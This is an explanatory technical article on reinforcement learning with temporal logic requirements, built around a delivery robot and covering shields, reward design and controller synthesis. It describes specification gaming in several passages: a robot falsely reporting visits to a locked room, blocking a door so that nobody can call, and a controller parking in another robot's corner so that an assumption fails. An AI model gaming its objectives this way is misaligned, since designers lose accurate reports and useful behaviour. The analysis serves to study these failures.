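| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

CyclER uses the last path. This also keeps it from relying on a path that the robot cannot follow because the yellow and green regions do not overlap. CyclER can also reward the robot for getting closer to the next region if the designer supplies a measurement such as distance.

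Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in three simulated environments where the robot could also earn rewards or penalties unrelated to the formula. FlatWorld is the example with coloured regions. In Zones, a robot has to keep visiting four regions, and in Buttons it has to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. The table shows the average number of visits to an accepting state per run:

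| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay under other automaton states | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same replay, without the unrelated reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Removing the distraction helped a little, but rarity was clearly a separate problem. In Zones and Buttons, CyclER also used distance measurements, which the replay method did not have. This does not seem to explain the difference, because two other methods that used them also scored zero in both environments. Two or three visits are still far from an endless patrol, and the averages do not show how many runs ended in a violation.

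The designer also has to choose how much weight to give the requirement relative to the unrelated reward. In FlatWorld, a weight of 100 produced no visits to an accepting state and a weight of 300 produced two per run. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough weight always puts the requirement first if there is a gap between the best policies and all the others. The weight that suffices depends on that gap, which the designer usually does not know.

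### Following the slope

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, attack the same problem using a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the robot's action would change what happens next. Ordinarily this does not help with an LTL reward, which jumps from 0 to a positive value when a proposition becomes true and is flat everywhere else. They therefore replace each yes-or-no proposition with a probability. If a measurement g is positive when the proposition is true, the probability is

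1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

The automaton then has a probability of being in each of several states, and the reward depends on the probability that it is in an accepting state. A small move towards the goal now raises the reward slightly, so the learner can follow the gradient.

The experiments used a cart with a pole and simulated robots with one, two and four legs. The cart had to stay below a speed limit, keep returning to the middle of the track and bring the tip of the pole to two heights in order. The automaton for this task has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earns a reward. Two learning algorithms that used the slopes reached scores above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps. Of two standard algorithms, one learned nothing useful in any of its five runs, even after 100 million steps, and the other failed in one of its five. On the one-legged robot, the better standard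 algorithm converged but needed the full 100 million steps, compared with 20 million for the algorithms that used slopes.

The improvement came from the smoothed reward and the simulator together. With the original reward, the slope-following algorithms mostly did worse than the standard ones. The standard algorithms gained nothing from the smoothed reward because they do not use slopes.

The smoothing can also reward a robot for almost arriving. Suppose the delivery robot waits forever at a spot where the formula above gives it a 1% chance of being at the desk. With G F goal as the requirement and the discount factors from the nursery experiment, it would score about 0.91 without ever reaching the desk. According to the paper, the probability has to be exactly 0 or 1 once the measurement is far enough from the boundary, and the method relies on rounding in the computer's arithmetic for this.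 A designer would do well to check the final policy against the original yes-or-no propositions.

### One policy for formulas it has not seen

All the methods so far train a policy for one formula, so a robot that gets a new patrol route has to be trained again. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a single policy that can follow new formulas without further training, as long as they use the same propositions.

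The policy trains on random sequences of short tasks rather than on formulas. Each task is defined by what to reach and what to avoid on the way. Completing a sequence earns a reward of 1, while running into something forbidden gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. Training starts with sequences that contain a single place to reach and later moves on to longer ones with things to avoid. It also produces a value function, which estimates how well the robot would do on any given sequence from its current position.

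When the robot receives a formula, the software:

1. builds a limit-deterministic automaton for it;
2. searches for every path from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state;
3. turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and avoid;
4. picks the sequence with the highest estimated value, which the policy follows until the automaton changes state.

It then chooses again from the new state. For the delivery robot's patrol, one sequence would be "reach the desk and avoid the stairwell, then reach the charger and avoid the stairwell", repeated several times rather than endlessly because the network can only take a finite input.

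Because the value function scores the whole sequence, the robot can plan ahead. If it may go to either a green or a yellow region but must never touch blue, it can choose yellow when the way to green passes too close to blue. It can also choose whichever of two green regions is nearer to its next destination. Methods that complete one subtask at a time tend to go to the nearest green region, even when this makes the whole route longer.

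Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with two earlier methods after 15 million training steps in each of three environments. On 16 complex formulas that a robot can complete in finite time, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes and had the highest success rate, or shared it, on every one. It also needed the fewest steps on 13 of them. Only one of the earlier methods, GCRL-LTL, can handle endless tasks. The next table gives the average number of completed rounds per episode on six patrols, two in each environment:

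| Environment | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with letters | 6.74 and 1.49 | 17.84 and 3.05 |
| Robot among coloured zones | 3.14 and 1.31 | 4.16 and 1.71 |
| Plane with overlapping regions | 7.20 and 4.64 | 12.12 and 6.98 |

DeepLTL completed more rounds on every patrol, but its advantage was much smaller for the robot in the coloured zones, which has the most complicated movements. Faster policies complete more rounds, so the count does not show whether a policy would have kept going safely.

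Jackermeier and Abate deliberately designed DeepLTL to favour speed. It discounts every step in the ordinary way, so it may accept a somewhat lower probability of satisfying the formula in order to finish sooner. They say the method also works with eventual discounting, which comes closer to maximising that probability. With either kind of discounting, the neural network has to generalise to sequences it was not trained on. No theorem covers how well it will do so, so a designer with a new formula gets a policy immediately but has to test it.

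### When one of the places is out of reach

If the delivery robot must keep visiting its charger, the desk and the room with the call button, and somebody locks the room, the satisfaction probability drops to zero for every policy. A robot that still goes back and forth between the charger and the desk scores no better than one that never moves. The bits that Oura and colleagues add do not help, because the robot earns one reward for the charger and one for the desk, then nothing more, since the round cannot end without a visit to the locked room.

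*Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and Kan, 2021) deals with patrols of this kind. One example is a place surrounded by water after heavy rain. The learner does not know beforehand which places the robot can reach.

In Cai and colleagues' method, the learner chooses at each step both an action and the propositions that the automaton will read. If these differ from the true ones, the learner incurs a violation cost equal to the smallest number of propositions that would have to change to allow the automaton's move. When the room is locked, the robot can report *answer* once per round without being in the room, at a violation cost of 1, and carry on with the rest of the patrol. Cai and colleagues call the resulting learning problem a relaxed product and prove that it always contains a way to satisfy the automaton for ever, even if the real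 building does not. If the whole patrol is possible, the robot can also satisfy the automaton by reporting only true propositions, with no violation cost.

The learner maximises the discounted sum of

(reward for accepting states) − β · (violation cost),

where β is a weight. Cai and colleagues want the robot to satisfy the automaton first and keep the violation cost low second. They prove that with a large enough reward and a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy does satisfy the automaton in the relaxed product.

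The weight β still has to be chosen carefully, because pretending to visit a place is faster than driving there. Suppose each of the three places earns a reward of 1 and γ is close to 1. A robot that drives between the charger and the desk and only pretends to visit the locked room earns 3 − β per round of 16 steps. A robot that stays at its charger and pretends to visit both other places earns 3 − 2β every three steps. With β = 1, staying put earns 1/3 per step and driving only 1/8, so the robot learns to stay at its charger and report a complete patrol. With β = 2, staying put earns a negative reward, while driving still earns a positive one. For this patrol, β has to lie between about 1.35 and 3. These limits depend on the distances and on how many places the robot can't reach.

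The violation cost also treats all propositions alike. Ignoring *hazard* for one step incurs the same penalty as counting a visit to the room that never happened, so a robot could learn to cut through a forbidden area if this shortened its round enough. A designer who would give up a visit but not risk a fall should make only the visits soft and leave G ¬hazard to a shield.

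## Answer every request: request-response requirements

A patrol follows a schedule that the designer chose, but a robot with a call button also has to react to events it does not control. For the delivery robot, the requirement is

G (request → F answer),

"whenever someone presses the button, the robot is in the room then or later".

This is a pure liveness property because any finite beginning, with any number of unanswered calls, can be extended to satisfy the formula by making *answer* true at every later moment. A safety shield would therefore have nothing to block.

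A learner needs only one extra bit to keep track of it, a flag called *pending*. At each moment, the automaton updates the flag:

- If *answer* is true, the flag goes off.
- If *request* is true and *answer* is not, the flag goes on.
- Otherwise the flag stays as it was.

The requirement holds exactly when the flag is off at infinitely many moments, by Manna and Pnueli's equivalence. This is a Büchi condition whose accepting states are those with the flag off. The rewards for patrolling therefore work here too, on a product with 714 × 2 = 1,428 states. If the designer instead rewarded the robot only when the flag switched from on to off, a robot that had answered every call would get no more reward once people stopped calling.

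A robot can satisfy this formula and still be useless, because it can take longer and longer to answer, answer many calls with a single visit, or prevent people from calling at all.

### Late answers and deadlines

The formula puts no limit on the wait. The robot may take a minute to answer the first call, a day for the second and a year for the third. The remedy is a deadline of k steps:

G (request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ answer)),

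where Xᵏ stands for k "next" operators in a row. Like the deadline for reaching the desk, this turns the requirement into a safety property. The automaton now counts how long the oldest call has waited, which takes k + 1 states and a violation state, and an ordinary safety shield can enforce the result.

A deadline that is too short makes the robot useless in a different way. Suppose the room opens off the middle of the south lane, five moves from both the charger and the desk. With k = 5, the robot can go to either place, as long as it sets off for the room as soon as someone presses the button. With k = 4, the shield has to keep the robot away from both places, because someone might press the button while it is at one of them.

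Deadlines are also hard to guarantee when moves can fail at random. Suppose each move had a one-in-ten chance of leaving the robot where it was, and the robot had ten steps to make the five moves. Even if it always set off at once, it would miss the deadline for about one call in 6,800. If calls kept coming forever, the satisfaction probability would therefore be zero, as it is for an endless patrol past the stairs. The original formula, which has no deadline, would still hold with probability 1.

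Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, measured how much reward a deadline costs. Their software first computes a set of moves that guarantees the requirement, and the robot then learns which of these moves earn the most. In one test, two robots took turns moving on a 3 × 3 grid. The learner had to avoid collisions and keep returning to either of two corners. It earned 1 whenever it stood diagonally next to the other robot, which it had to discover for itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible total was 10. A counter limited the number of moves between visits to a corner:

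| Counter limit | Reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |
| No counter | 5.74 | 10 s |

A looser deadline gives more reward but takes longer to learn, because the counter adds states. The learner with no deadline, however, earned least. A safety property has a single largest set of permitted behaviours, and the software can let the learner use all of it. "Infinitely often" generally has no such set, because the robot may always delay its visit by one more move but may not delay it for ever. The software therefore has to choose a smaller set, and in this test it left out many of the best strategies.

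The same difficulty can leave the learner without a best policy. Wen and colleagues give an example in which the robot earns a reward for every step it stays put but must eventually leave. Staying one step longer always earns more, so no policy with finite memory is optimal.

### One answer for many calls

If three people press the button before the robot arrives, a single visit turns the flag off. This is fine for a lift, but if the robot brings one parcel per visit, two people get nothing. The designer can give each caller separate propositions, where *answer₁* means that the robot hands a parcel to caller 1:

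G (request₁ → F answer₁) ∧ G (request₂ → F answer₂) ∧ G ¬(answer₁ ∧ answer₂)

Each caller needs a separate flag, so n callers multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. A caller who presses twice can still receive only one parcel. A finite automaton cannot track an unlimited backlog, so the designer must limit the queue or use a button that ignores further presses until the robot has come.

*Temporal Reasoning without Transitive Tables* (2007) uses separate requests and grants in the same way for programs that share a resource. It adds a condition that designers often overlook, which is that nobody should receive the resource without having asked for it. For caller 1, this is

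G (¬answer₁ → ((¬answer₁) W request₁)).

It also gives a formula for "first come, first served". If caller 1 is waiting and caller 2 has not called, the robot must serve caller 1 before caller 2:

G ((request₁ ∧ ¬request₂ ∧ ¬answer₂) → ((¬answer₂) U answer₁)).

This assumes that a request stays on until the robot answers it.

### Requests that never come

If nobody ever presses the button, G (request → F answer) is true whatever the robot does. A robot can satisfy it by parking outside the door so that nobody can get to the button. Researchers in program verification call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes it as a major practical problem, because a formula can pass an automatic check even when the system does not do what the designer intended.

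A robot can even score higher by blocking the door than by answering every call. With the two discount factors from the nursery experiment, a robot that blocks the door scores 1, because the flag is always off. A robot that answers every call, but has a call waiting a quarter of the time, scores about 0.9997.

Adding G F request would not be a fair remedy, since the robot would then fail whenever people simply had nothing to ask for. If the designer knows how the robot could prevent calls, a safety formula can rule it out. With a proposition *door* for the cell outside the room, the repaired requirement is

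G (request → F answer) ∧ G (door → X ¬door),

which lets the robot pass the door but not stop there. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) has a more general solution for programs that share a resource. It does require G F request, but only under the assumption that the user always wants to make another request. A designer could test a trained robot in the same way, by simulating a person who tries to press the button at every opportunity.

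Learning robots do find vacuous solutions. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, trained agents to cross a small grid with holes under the formula

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset).

Two equally short routes lead to the goal. One crosses a square that makes *act* true and later one that makes *reset* true, while the other avoids *act*. To tell whether a successful run needed *reset*, Bacchiani makes *reset* impossible, which changes the last part of the formula to G ¬act. If the run still satisfies the formula, the original clause was vacuous on that run.

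He trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. Almost all the policies satisfied the formula and earned the same task reward, but they differed in how often the clause was vacuous. When agents were rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula at the end, the clause was vacuous 24 percentage points more often than in comparable policies. With extra rewards for progress through the formula, it was vacuous 17 points less often. Agents rewarded only for the task showed no clear difference. In a taxi task where a maintenance warning required the agent to visit a certain place, every reward led to policies that never triggered the warning.

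A robot can satisfy a request-response requirement vacuously by avoiding requests. The designer may want it to avoid triggering maintenance warnings but not to avoid callers. Both requirements have the same form, so only the designer can decide whether a vacuous solution is acceptable.

Bacchiani proves that removing a clause and training again can be a misleading test of whether the clause matters. If some policy is certain to satisfy the full formula, it is also optimal for the weaker formula without the clause, at least when rewards depend only on satisfaction. A difference between the two trained policies may then reflect only which of several equally good policies the learner happened to find.

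### A shield that enforces "eventually"

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which can enforce liveness requirements without a deadline. A shield of this kind works on an already trained policy and changes only the probabilities with which the policy chooses actions. The designer must know which transitions are possible, but doesn't need to know their probabilities or the rewards.

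Before the robot starts, the software combines the possible transitions with the automaton for the requirement and solves a game, much as it would for a safety shield. But instead of a list of permitted actions, it produces conditions on "edges", which are pairs of a state and an action:

- **Unsafe edges** are ones the robot must never use, such as the moves into the slippery cell.
- **Co-live edges** are ones it may use only finitely often. For F G charger, these include the moves that leave the charger.
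- **Live groups** are sets of edges. If the robot is in states where a group offers an edge infinitely often, it must use edges from that group infinitely often.

For the call button, one live group could contain the move into the room from the cell outside it while a call is pending. Another could contain the moves that lead to that cell, with further groups for cells farther out. A robot that keeps using each group whenever it has the chance must eventually reach the room, but it can do other things first for any length of time.

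While the robot is running, the shield counts how often it has used each co-live edge. For each live group, it counts how many chances the robot has missed since it last used an edge from the group. Let p be the probability that the trained policy gives to an action, and λ the enforcement parameter (γ in the paper), which sets how strongly the shield intervenes. The shield gives each action a new weight:

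| Type of edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 |
| Co-live | p − λ × (number of uses) |
| In a live group | p + λ × (number of missed chances) |
| Any other | p |

It replaces negative weights with zero and divides by the total to get probabilities. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold and rescales the rest.

For example, suppose the trained policy gives a live action a probability of 0.02, λ is 0.1 and the robot has missed five chances. The action's weight is 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52. The other actions have a total weight of 0.98, so the new probability is 0.52/1.5, or about 0.35. After ten missed chances, it is 0.51. Once the robot takes the action, the counter resets to zero and the probability returns to 0.02.

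The threshold prevents the robot from missing its chances forever. With a threshold of 0.01, every action outside the group has fallen to 0.01 or below after 990 missed chances, and the shield removes them all. Co-live actions disappear sooner, since with λ = 0.1 the robot can use each one at most ten times.

Anand and colleagues prove that for any λ above zero, the shielded robot satisfies the requirement if it starts in a state from which this is possible. The guarantee covers every run if the software treats chance as an opponent when it solves the game, and holds with probability 1 if the software treats chance as random. The trained policy has to give every action a positive probability, which the designer can ensure by adding a little randomness.

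They also show that the shield need not reduce the reward much. If the robot can satisfy the requirement from every state, a small enough λ and threshold keep the discounted reward as close as desired to that of the original policy. For the average reward per step, they prove this for Büchi requirements, provided the robot can also get from any state to any other. But with a small λ, the robot may answer requests very late. The designer can change λ during a run, add new requirements, or mark an action as unavailable if a motor fails.

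### Infinitely often, but hardly ever

A policy that explores at random may not need a shield to satisfy "infinitely often". If the robot can get from any state to any other, and its policy gives every action a positive probability, it will visit every state infinitely often with probability 1. However, Anand and colleagues point out that in practice such a policy visits the required places extremely rarely.

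The delivery robot shows how rarely. Suppose it has learned to prefer its charger, five moves from the room. At the charger it waits with a probability of 98%, and in each cell on the way it turns back with a probability of 98%. Otherwise it takes one step towards the room. Someone presses the button while the robot is at its charger:

| Shield | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| None | 300 million steps |
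| STARs, λ = 0.1 | 2,400 steps |
| STARs, λ = 1 | 98 steps |
| Shortest possible | 5 steps |

The calculation for STARs assumes a separate live group for each distance from the room and ignores the threshold. All these policies satisfy G (request → F answer) with probability 1, so the satisfaction probability does not distinguish between them.

Adding randomness is a poor remedy because it makes the robot wander everywhere more often. Anand and colleagues tested this on 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells on each side. In each grid, they trained a policy to maximize reward per step while ignoring a region the robot was supposed to keep visiting. They then applied either STARs or extra randomness and ran the robot for 100,000 steps.

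For the same average reward, the robots with STARs visited the region much more often than those with extra randomness, whose visits stayed very rare however much reward they gave up. With STARs, a higher λ brought more visits and less reward. Reward fell more steeply in the 189 grids where the region was far from the rewards than in the 194 where it was close, because each visit took the robot away from the rewards for longer.

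These results are averages over many grids, so they do not show the longest wait on any one grid. The researchers also had no access to the most similar earlier shields, so they could compare their method only with added randomness. That is a weak baseline, but the comparison does show that a guarantee "with probability 1" is not enough to make a robot useful.

STARs were also tested on a simulated lunar lander. The trained policy landed safely but not always on the landing pad, so the shield's task was to make it land there. A safety shield could prevent crashes but could not guide the lander to the pad. To compute the shield, the software divided the lander's continuous positions and speeds into a grid. The paper includes recordings of the lander with and without the shield but no success rates, so this test shows only that the method can be applied outside a grid world.

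### Requirements that depend on others

No robot can answer a call if somebody keeps the door locked. Designers often deal with this by writing the requirement as

assumption → guarantee,

where the assumption describes how the environment behaves. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, use this form for robots that plan rather than learn. They restrict both sides to starting conditions, rules for each step and goals that must come true infinitely often. In exchange, software can construct a controller in time that grows with the cube of the number of states. For unrestricted LTL, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A request-response requirement fits this form with the help of the flag, as G F ¬pending.

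In one of their examples, a robot looks for Nemo in four regions of a building. When it sees him, it stops and turns on its camera, and when he disappears, it resumes the search. One of the goals is G F (region₁ ∨ Nemo), which requires the robot to keep returning to region 1 unless Nemo is in view. The designer assumes that the sensor's reading can change only in the four regions. If the robot detects Nemo somewhere else, the controller has no next step and the robot stops.

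An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so once the assumption has failed, the robot satisfies the requirement whatever it does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that this holds even if the robot caused the failure. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures one near the end of the match.

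One of their examples fits the call button:

(G F request ∧ G (request → X ((¬request) W answer))) → G (request → F answer)

The assumption is that people keep pressing the button, but that nobody presses it again until the robot has answered. A robot that never answers a call satisfies this formula, because the assumption then fails. If people wait for an answer, they never press again, so G F request is false. If they do press again, they break the rule against repeated presses. That rule was useful for making sure that each call got its own answer, but as an assumption it lets the robot satisfy the formula without answering at all.

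Software for constructing controllers does find such solutions. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) describe a robot that must visit two corners of a six-cell maze infinitely often. It shares the maze with another robot, which is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners. The program slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to pass, then parks in one of its corners for ever. The other robot can no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the formula is true.

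To fix this, they require that at every point in a run, the environment can still fulfil the assumption. They call a controller that meets this requirement non-conflicting. In the maze, such a controller lets the other robot through and then makes its own visits.

No LTL formula can express this condition, because it depends on what could still happen as well as on what does. Suppose a controller allows many runs, and the other robot reaches its corner in only some of them. The controller may be non-conflicting because those runs always remain possible. If they were removed, it would no longer be non-conflicting, even though the remaining runs would be unchanged. The condition therefore has to be built into the algorithm that constructs the controller. Majumdar and colleagues give such an algorithm, and its running time grows with the number of states at the same rate as the usual algorithm's.

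Restricting a learner to a set of permitted moves does not remove the problem. Wen and colleagues used slugs to compute this set for a learner on a 4 × 4 grid. The learner had to keep visiting two corners only if another robot kept visiting the other two. If the permitted moves include a way to block the other robot, the learner can avoid this requirement, and it will do so if blocking earns more reward. Wen and colleagues report how much reward the learner earned but not whether it blocked the other robot.

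Even when the robot is cooperative, an assumption may fail for other reasons. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shield that detects this during a run and automatically repairs the formula. The repair is designed to keep the liveness goals achievable and to weaken them only when necessary.

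Bloem and colleagues also suggest ranking the outcomes instead of treating every true implication alike. The best outcome is keeping the guarantee, whether or not the assumption holds. The second best is breaking the guarantee when the assumption is false, and the worst is breaking it when the assumption is true. A simple way to apply this to a learning robot is to leave the assumption out of the formula and reward the robot for the calls it answers. The robot then gets no reward for ignoring the first caller, even if nobody ever calls again.

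## Recharge before the battery runs out

A round trip to the desk through the south lane uses 16 of the delivery robot's 20 units of charge, so the robot has to recharge after every delivery. Several formulas with different meanings could express "keep the battery charged".

### Four formulas for one battery

| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never empty | G ¬empty |
| Return when low | G (low → F charger) |
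| Return before empty | G (low → ((¬empty) U charger)) |
| Regular visits | G (charger ∨ X charger ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ charger) |

"Regular visits" requires that at every moment, the robot is at its charger or will be there within k steps. The next table shows which runs satisfy each formula, with k = 18:

| Run | Never empty | Return when low | Return before empty | Regular visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes round trips through the south lane and charges after each one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
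| Parks at the desk for ever with 12 units left | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parks in the south lane for ever with 8 units left | Yes | No | No | No |
| Runs flat, and a caretaker carries it to the charger the next day | No | Yes | No | No |

"Return when low" permits a flat battery because F charger sets no condition on what happens before the visit. A robot with a flat battery cannot reach the charger by itself, but the formula is still satisfied if someone carries it there. This matters in training, when someone usually does.

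"Never empty" has the opposite weakness. Waiting uses no charge, so a robot can meet this requirement by stopping forever with 8 units left.

"Return before empty" rules out both runs. It is equivalent to "never empty" and "return when low" together, except that it also accepts a robot that reaches the charger with no charge left. Once the battery is low, "return when low" guarantees a visit to the charger, and "never empty" guarantees some charge until then. The formula still accepts a robot that parks at the desk with 12 units, because *low* only becomes true at 10, but the battery is fine in that case.

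"Regular visits" does not mention the battery, so the designer has to choose k to suit it. Two visits can be up to k + 1 steps apart. The sixteen-move round trip needs k to be at least 15, and k can be at most 18 for the robot to arrive with at least one unit of charge left. The formula makes the robot leave the desk even when it is waiting there without using charge. If the battery ages and each move starts to use more than one unit, the robot can run flat between visits without violating the formula. The advantage is that a shield can enforce this safety property without reading the battery level.

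### How "never empty" leads to repeated charging

G ¬empty is a safety property too, but a shield for it does little to help the delivery robot. Waiting uses no charge, so a robot with one unit left can avoid an empty battery forever by standing still. The shield blocks only the move that would use the last unit, which leaves the robot stranded where it is.

Suppose instead that waiting also uses one unit per step, as it would on a robot whose computer and sensors stay on. The battery then runs out after twenty steps away from the charger, whatever the robot does. A run can satisfy G ¬empty only if the robot returns at least once every 19 steps, so "never empty" now implies "regular visits" with k = 18. The formula is unchanged and is still a safety property. The repeated charging follows from how the battery drains. Even if waiting uses no charge, "never empty" implies repeated charging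 when another requirement keeps the robot moving, such as a patrol between the desk and the room.

The shield must now keep the remaining charge above the number of moves to the charger. A robot that takes the south lane reaches the desk with 12 units of charge, eight moves from the charger by the safe route. It may wait for three steps, after which the shield permits only moves that bring it closer to the charger.

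Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, study the general form of this problem. In a consumption MDP, actions use up a resource that only certain "reload states" can refill. The controller must never run out and must also meet a second requirement, such as visiting a goal infinitely often with probability 1. They show that this problem can be solved in polynomial time. In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (2021), the controller pursues the goal until the resource is too low to continue safely, then goes to a reload state, refills and tries again. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, compute a shield for agents that cannot fully observe their state. The shield blocks any action that might eventually exhaust the resource, while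 a planning algorithm looks for an efficient way to the goal. In all three papers, the designer supplies a model of how the resource drains.

### A submarine that must surface

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield of this kind on a learner that played the Atari game Seaquest. The player steers a submarine that collects divers, avoids or destroys various objects, and has a limited supply of oxygen. The shield enforced two rules:

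- The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out.
- It must not surface if it has enough oxygen but has not collected any divers.

The oxygen rule corresponds to "never empty", with the surface as the charger. The divers rule prevents a submarine from satisfying the oxygen rule by surfacing all the time. It bans surfacing only while there is enough oxygen, so the two rules do not conflict when oxygen runs short.

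The learner was a neural network whose only input was the screen image, while the shield received the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. With the shield, the submarine never violated either rule and scored about the same as without it.

The paper does not report how often the unshielded submarine broke the rules, so the experiment does not show how much the shield had to correct. The experiment does show that a shield can work alongside a network that learns from images, as long as the shield has its own reliable measurements. A real robot would need accurate measurements of its battery level and position.

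### Time windows and measurements

The submarine refuels at a fixed place, and the game has a small set of actions. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) consider a robot that moves freely in a plane and must charge at moving stations. The aim is for the robot to charge on time in every training episode, including the first.

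They write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), which differs from LTL in two ways. Its propositions are inequalities about measurements, such as "the distance to the station is at most 1". Its temporal operators also have time windows:

- **F[a,b] φ** holds at time t if φ holds at some time between t + a and t + b.
- **G[a,b] φ** holds at time t if φ holds at every time between t + a and t + b.

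"Regular visits" becomes much shorter in this notation. For an episode of 300 steps and a window of 90, it is

G[0,210] F[0,90] charger.

At every step from 0 to 210, the robot must be at a charger or reach one within the next 90 steps. The last of these 90-step windows closes at step 300, when the episode ends.

STL also defines a run's robustness, which measures how strongly the run satisfies a formula and is negative if the run violates it. For "eventually" this is the value at the best moment in the window, and for "always" it is the value at the worst. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that must visit two regions within four time units. A path through the middle of both has a robustness of 0.3, while a path that barely enters one of them has 0.05.

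### Time left minus travel time

Yüksel and colleagues enforce the requirement with a control barrier function. This is a number, calculated from the robot's state and the time, that the controller tries to keep at or above zero. Here it is the time left before the deadline minus the longest time the journey could take:

margin = time left − (distance + charger's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance)

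The disturbance stands for anything that pushes the robot off course, such as wind. Suppose the robot is 30 units from a fixed charger, has a top speed of 1 unit per step, and has 60 steps of battery left. If the disturbance can slow it by up to 0.1, its guaranteed speed is only 0.9. The journey may then take 30/0.9 ≈ 33 steps, leaving about 27 steps of battery.

If the charger can move away at up to 0.2 units per step, it could be 12 units farther away by the deadline. The journey may then take 42/0.9 ≈ 47 steps, and the margin drops to about 13 steps.

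The formula sends the robot back no earlier than the worst case requires, even though a robot that set off now would catch the charger before the charger had moved the full 12 units. The robot gains at least 0.7 units per step on a charger moving away from it, so it needs up to 43 steps to close a gap of 30 units. The margin at that distance reaches zero when 43 steps are left.

When the robot has several places to visit, the software first looks for an order that lets the robot reach them all on time even in the worst case. It calculates a margin for each visit, accounting for travel between earlier visits, and uses the smallest one to constrain the robot. For recurring tasks such as charging, it prefers orders with fewer repeat visits, which leave more time for learning. If either of two chargers will do, it chooses the one with the larger margin.

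### Correcting the learner's action

At each step, the learner proposes a velocity. The software then adds the smallest correction that keeps the margin from falling by more than κ × margin per step, where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses (γ in the paper). The robot can move freely while the margin is large, and the limit tightens as the margin shrinks.

With κ = 0.1 and a fixed charger, the speeds from the example give these limits:

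| Margin | Fastest permitted fall per step | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2.7 | Move in any direction at full speed |
| 10 | 1 | Stand still or approach, but not move away |
| 5 | 0.5 | Approach at 0.45 or faster |
| 0 | 0 | Approach at 0.9 or faster |

At a margin of 10, the robot is barely allowed to stand still, because the margin falls by 1 per step even when it doesn't move. If the learner's action would move the robot away from the charger at a speed of 0.5 when the margin is 5, the software adds a speed of 0.95 towards the charger, so the robot approaches it at 0.45. The correction doesn't change any sideways motion unless the total speed would exceed the robot's top speed.

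The learner then trains on the velocity the robot actually used, so it doesn't have to estimate what its own proposal would have led to. The correction works with any learning algorithm and stops once the robot has made all the required visits in an episode.

When the motors are too weak to satisfy the limit, the software relaxes it by a slack σ, which it keeps as small as possible. Yüksel and colleagues prove that if the margin starts at or above zero, it never falls below −σ/κ, because at that point the relaxed limit no longer permits any fall. They interpret this as a bound on lateness, so with κ = 0.1 and a slack of at most 0.2, the robot would be at most two steps late.

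This bound depends on σ, which the software finds while the robot is running, and the theorem puts no upper limit on σ. A designer who needs a fixed limit on lateness beforehand would have to bound σ separately.

### Charging at moving stations

Yüksel and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with episodes of 300 steps. In both, the robot earned reward for reaching a goal region and monitoring it, while random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The robot could observe the current positions and velocities of the chargers and targets but had no information about their future paths.

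In the first simulation, two charging stations drove back and forth along roads, and the robot had to visit either one within every window of 90 steps. In the second, a single station moved in a circle, and the window was 110 steps. The robot also had two other appointments, with targets that moved at random:

F[0,60] G[0,10] target₁ ∧ F[150,180] G[0,10] target₂ ∧ G[0,190] F[0,110] charger

It had to reach each target within a time window and stay with it for ten steps.

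| Simulation | Requirement satisfied during training | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Charging only | 99.56% | Lower than without the requirement |
| Charging and two targets | 95.2% | Lower still |

The reward fell because the robot had to keep leaving the region where it earned reward. The second requirement took up more of each episode. It was also harder to satisfy because the targets could drift far apart, leaving the robot with little time to travel long distances.

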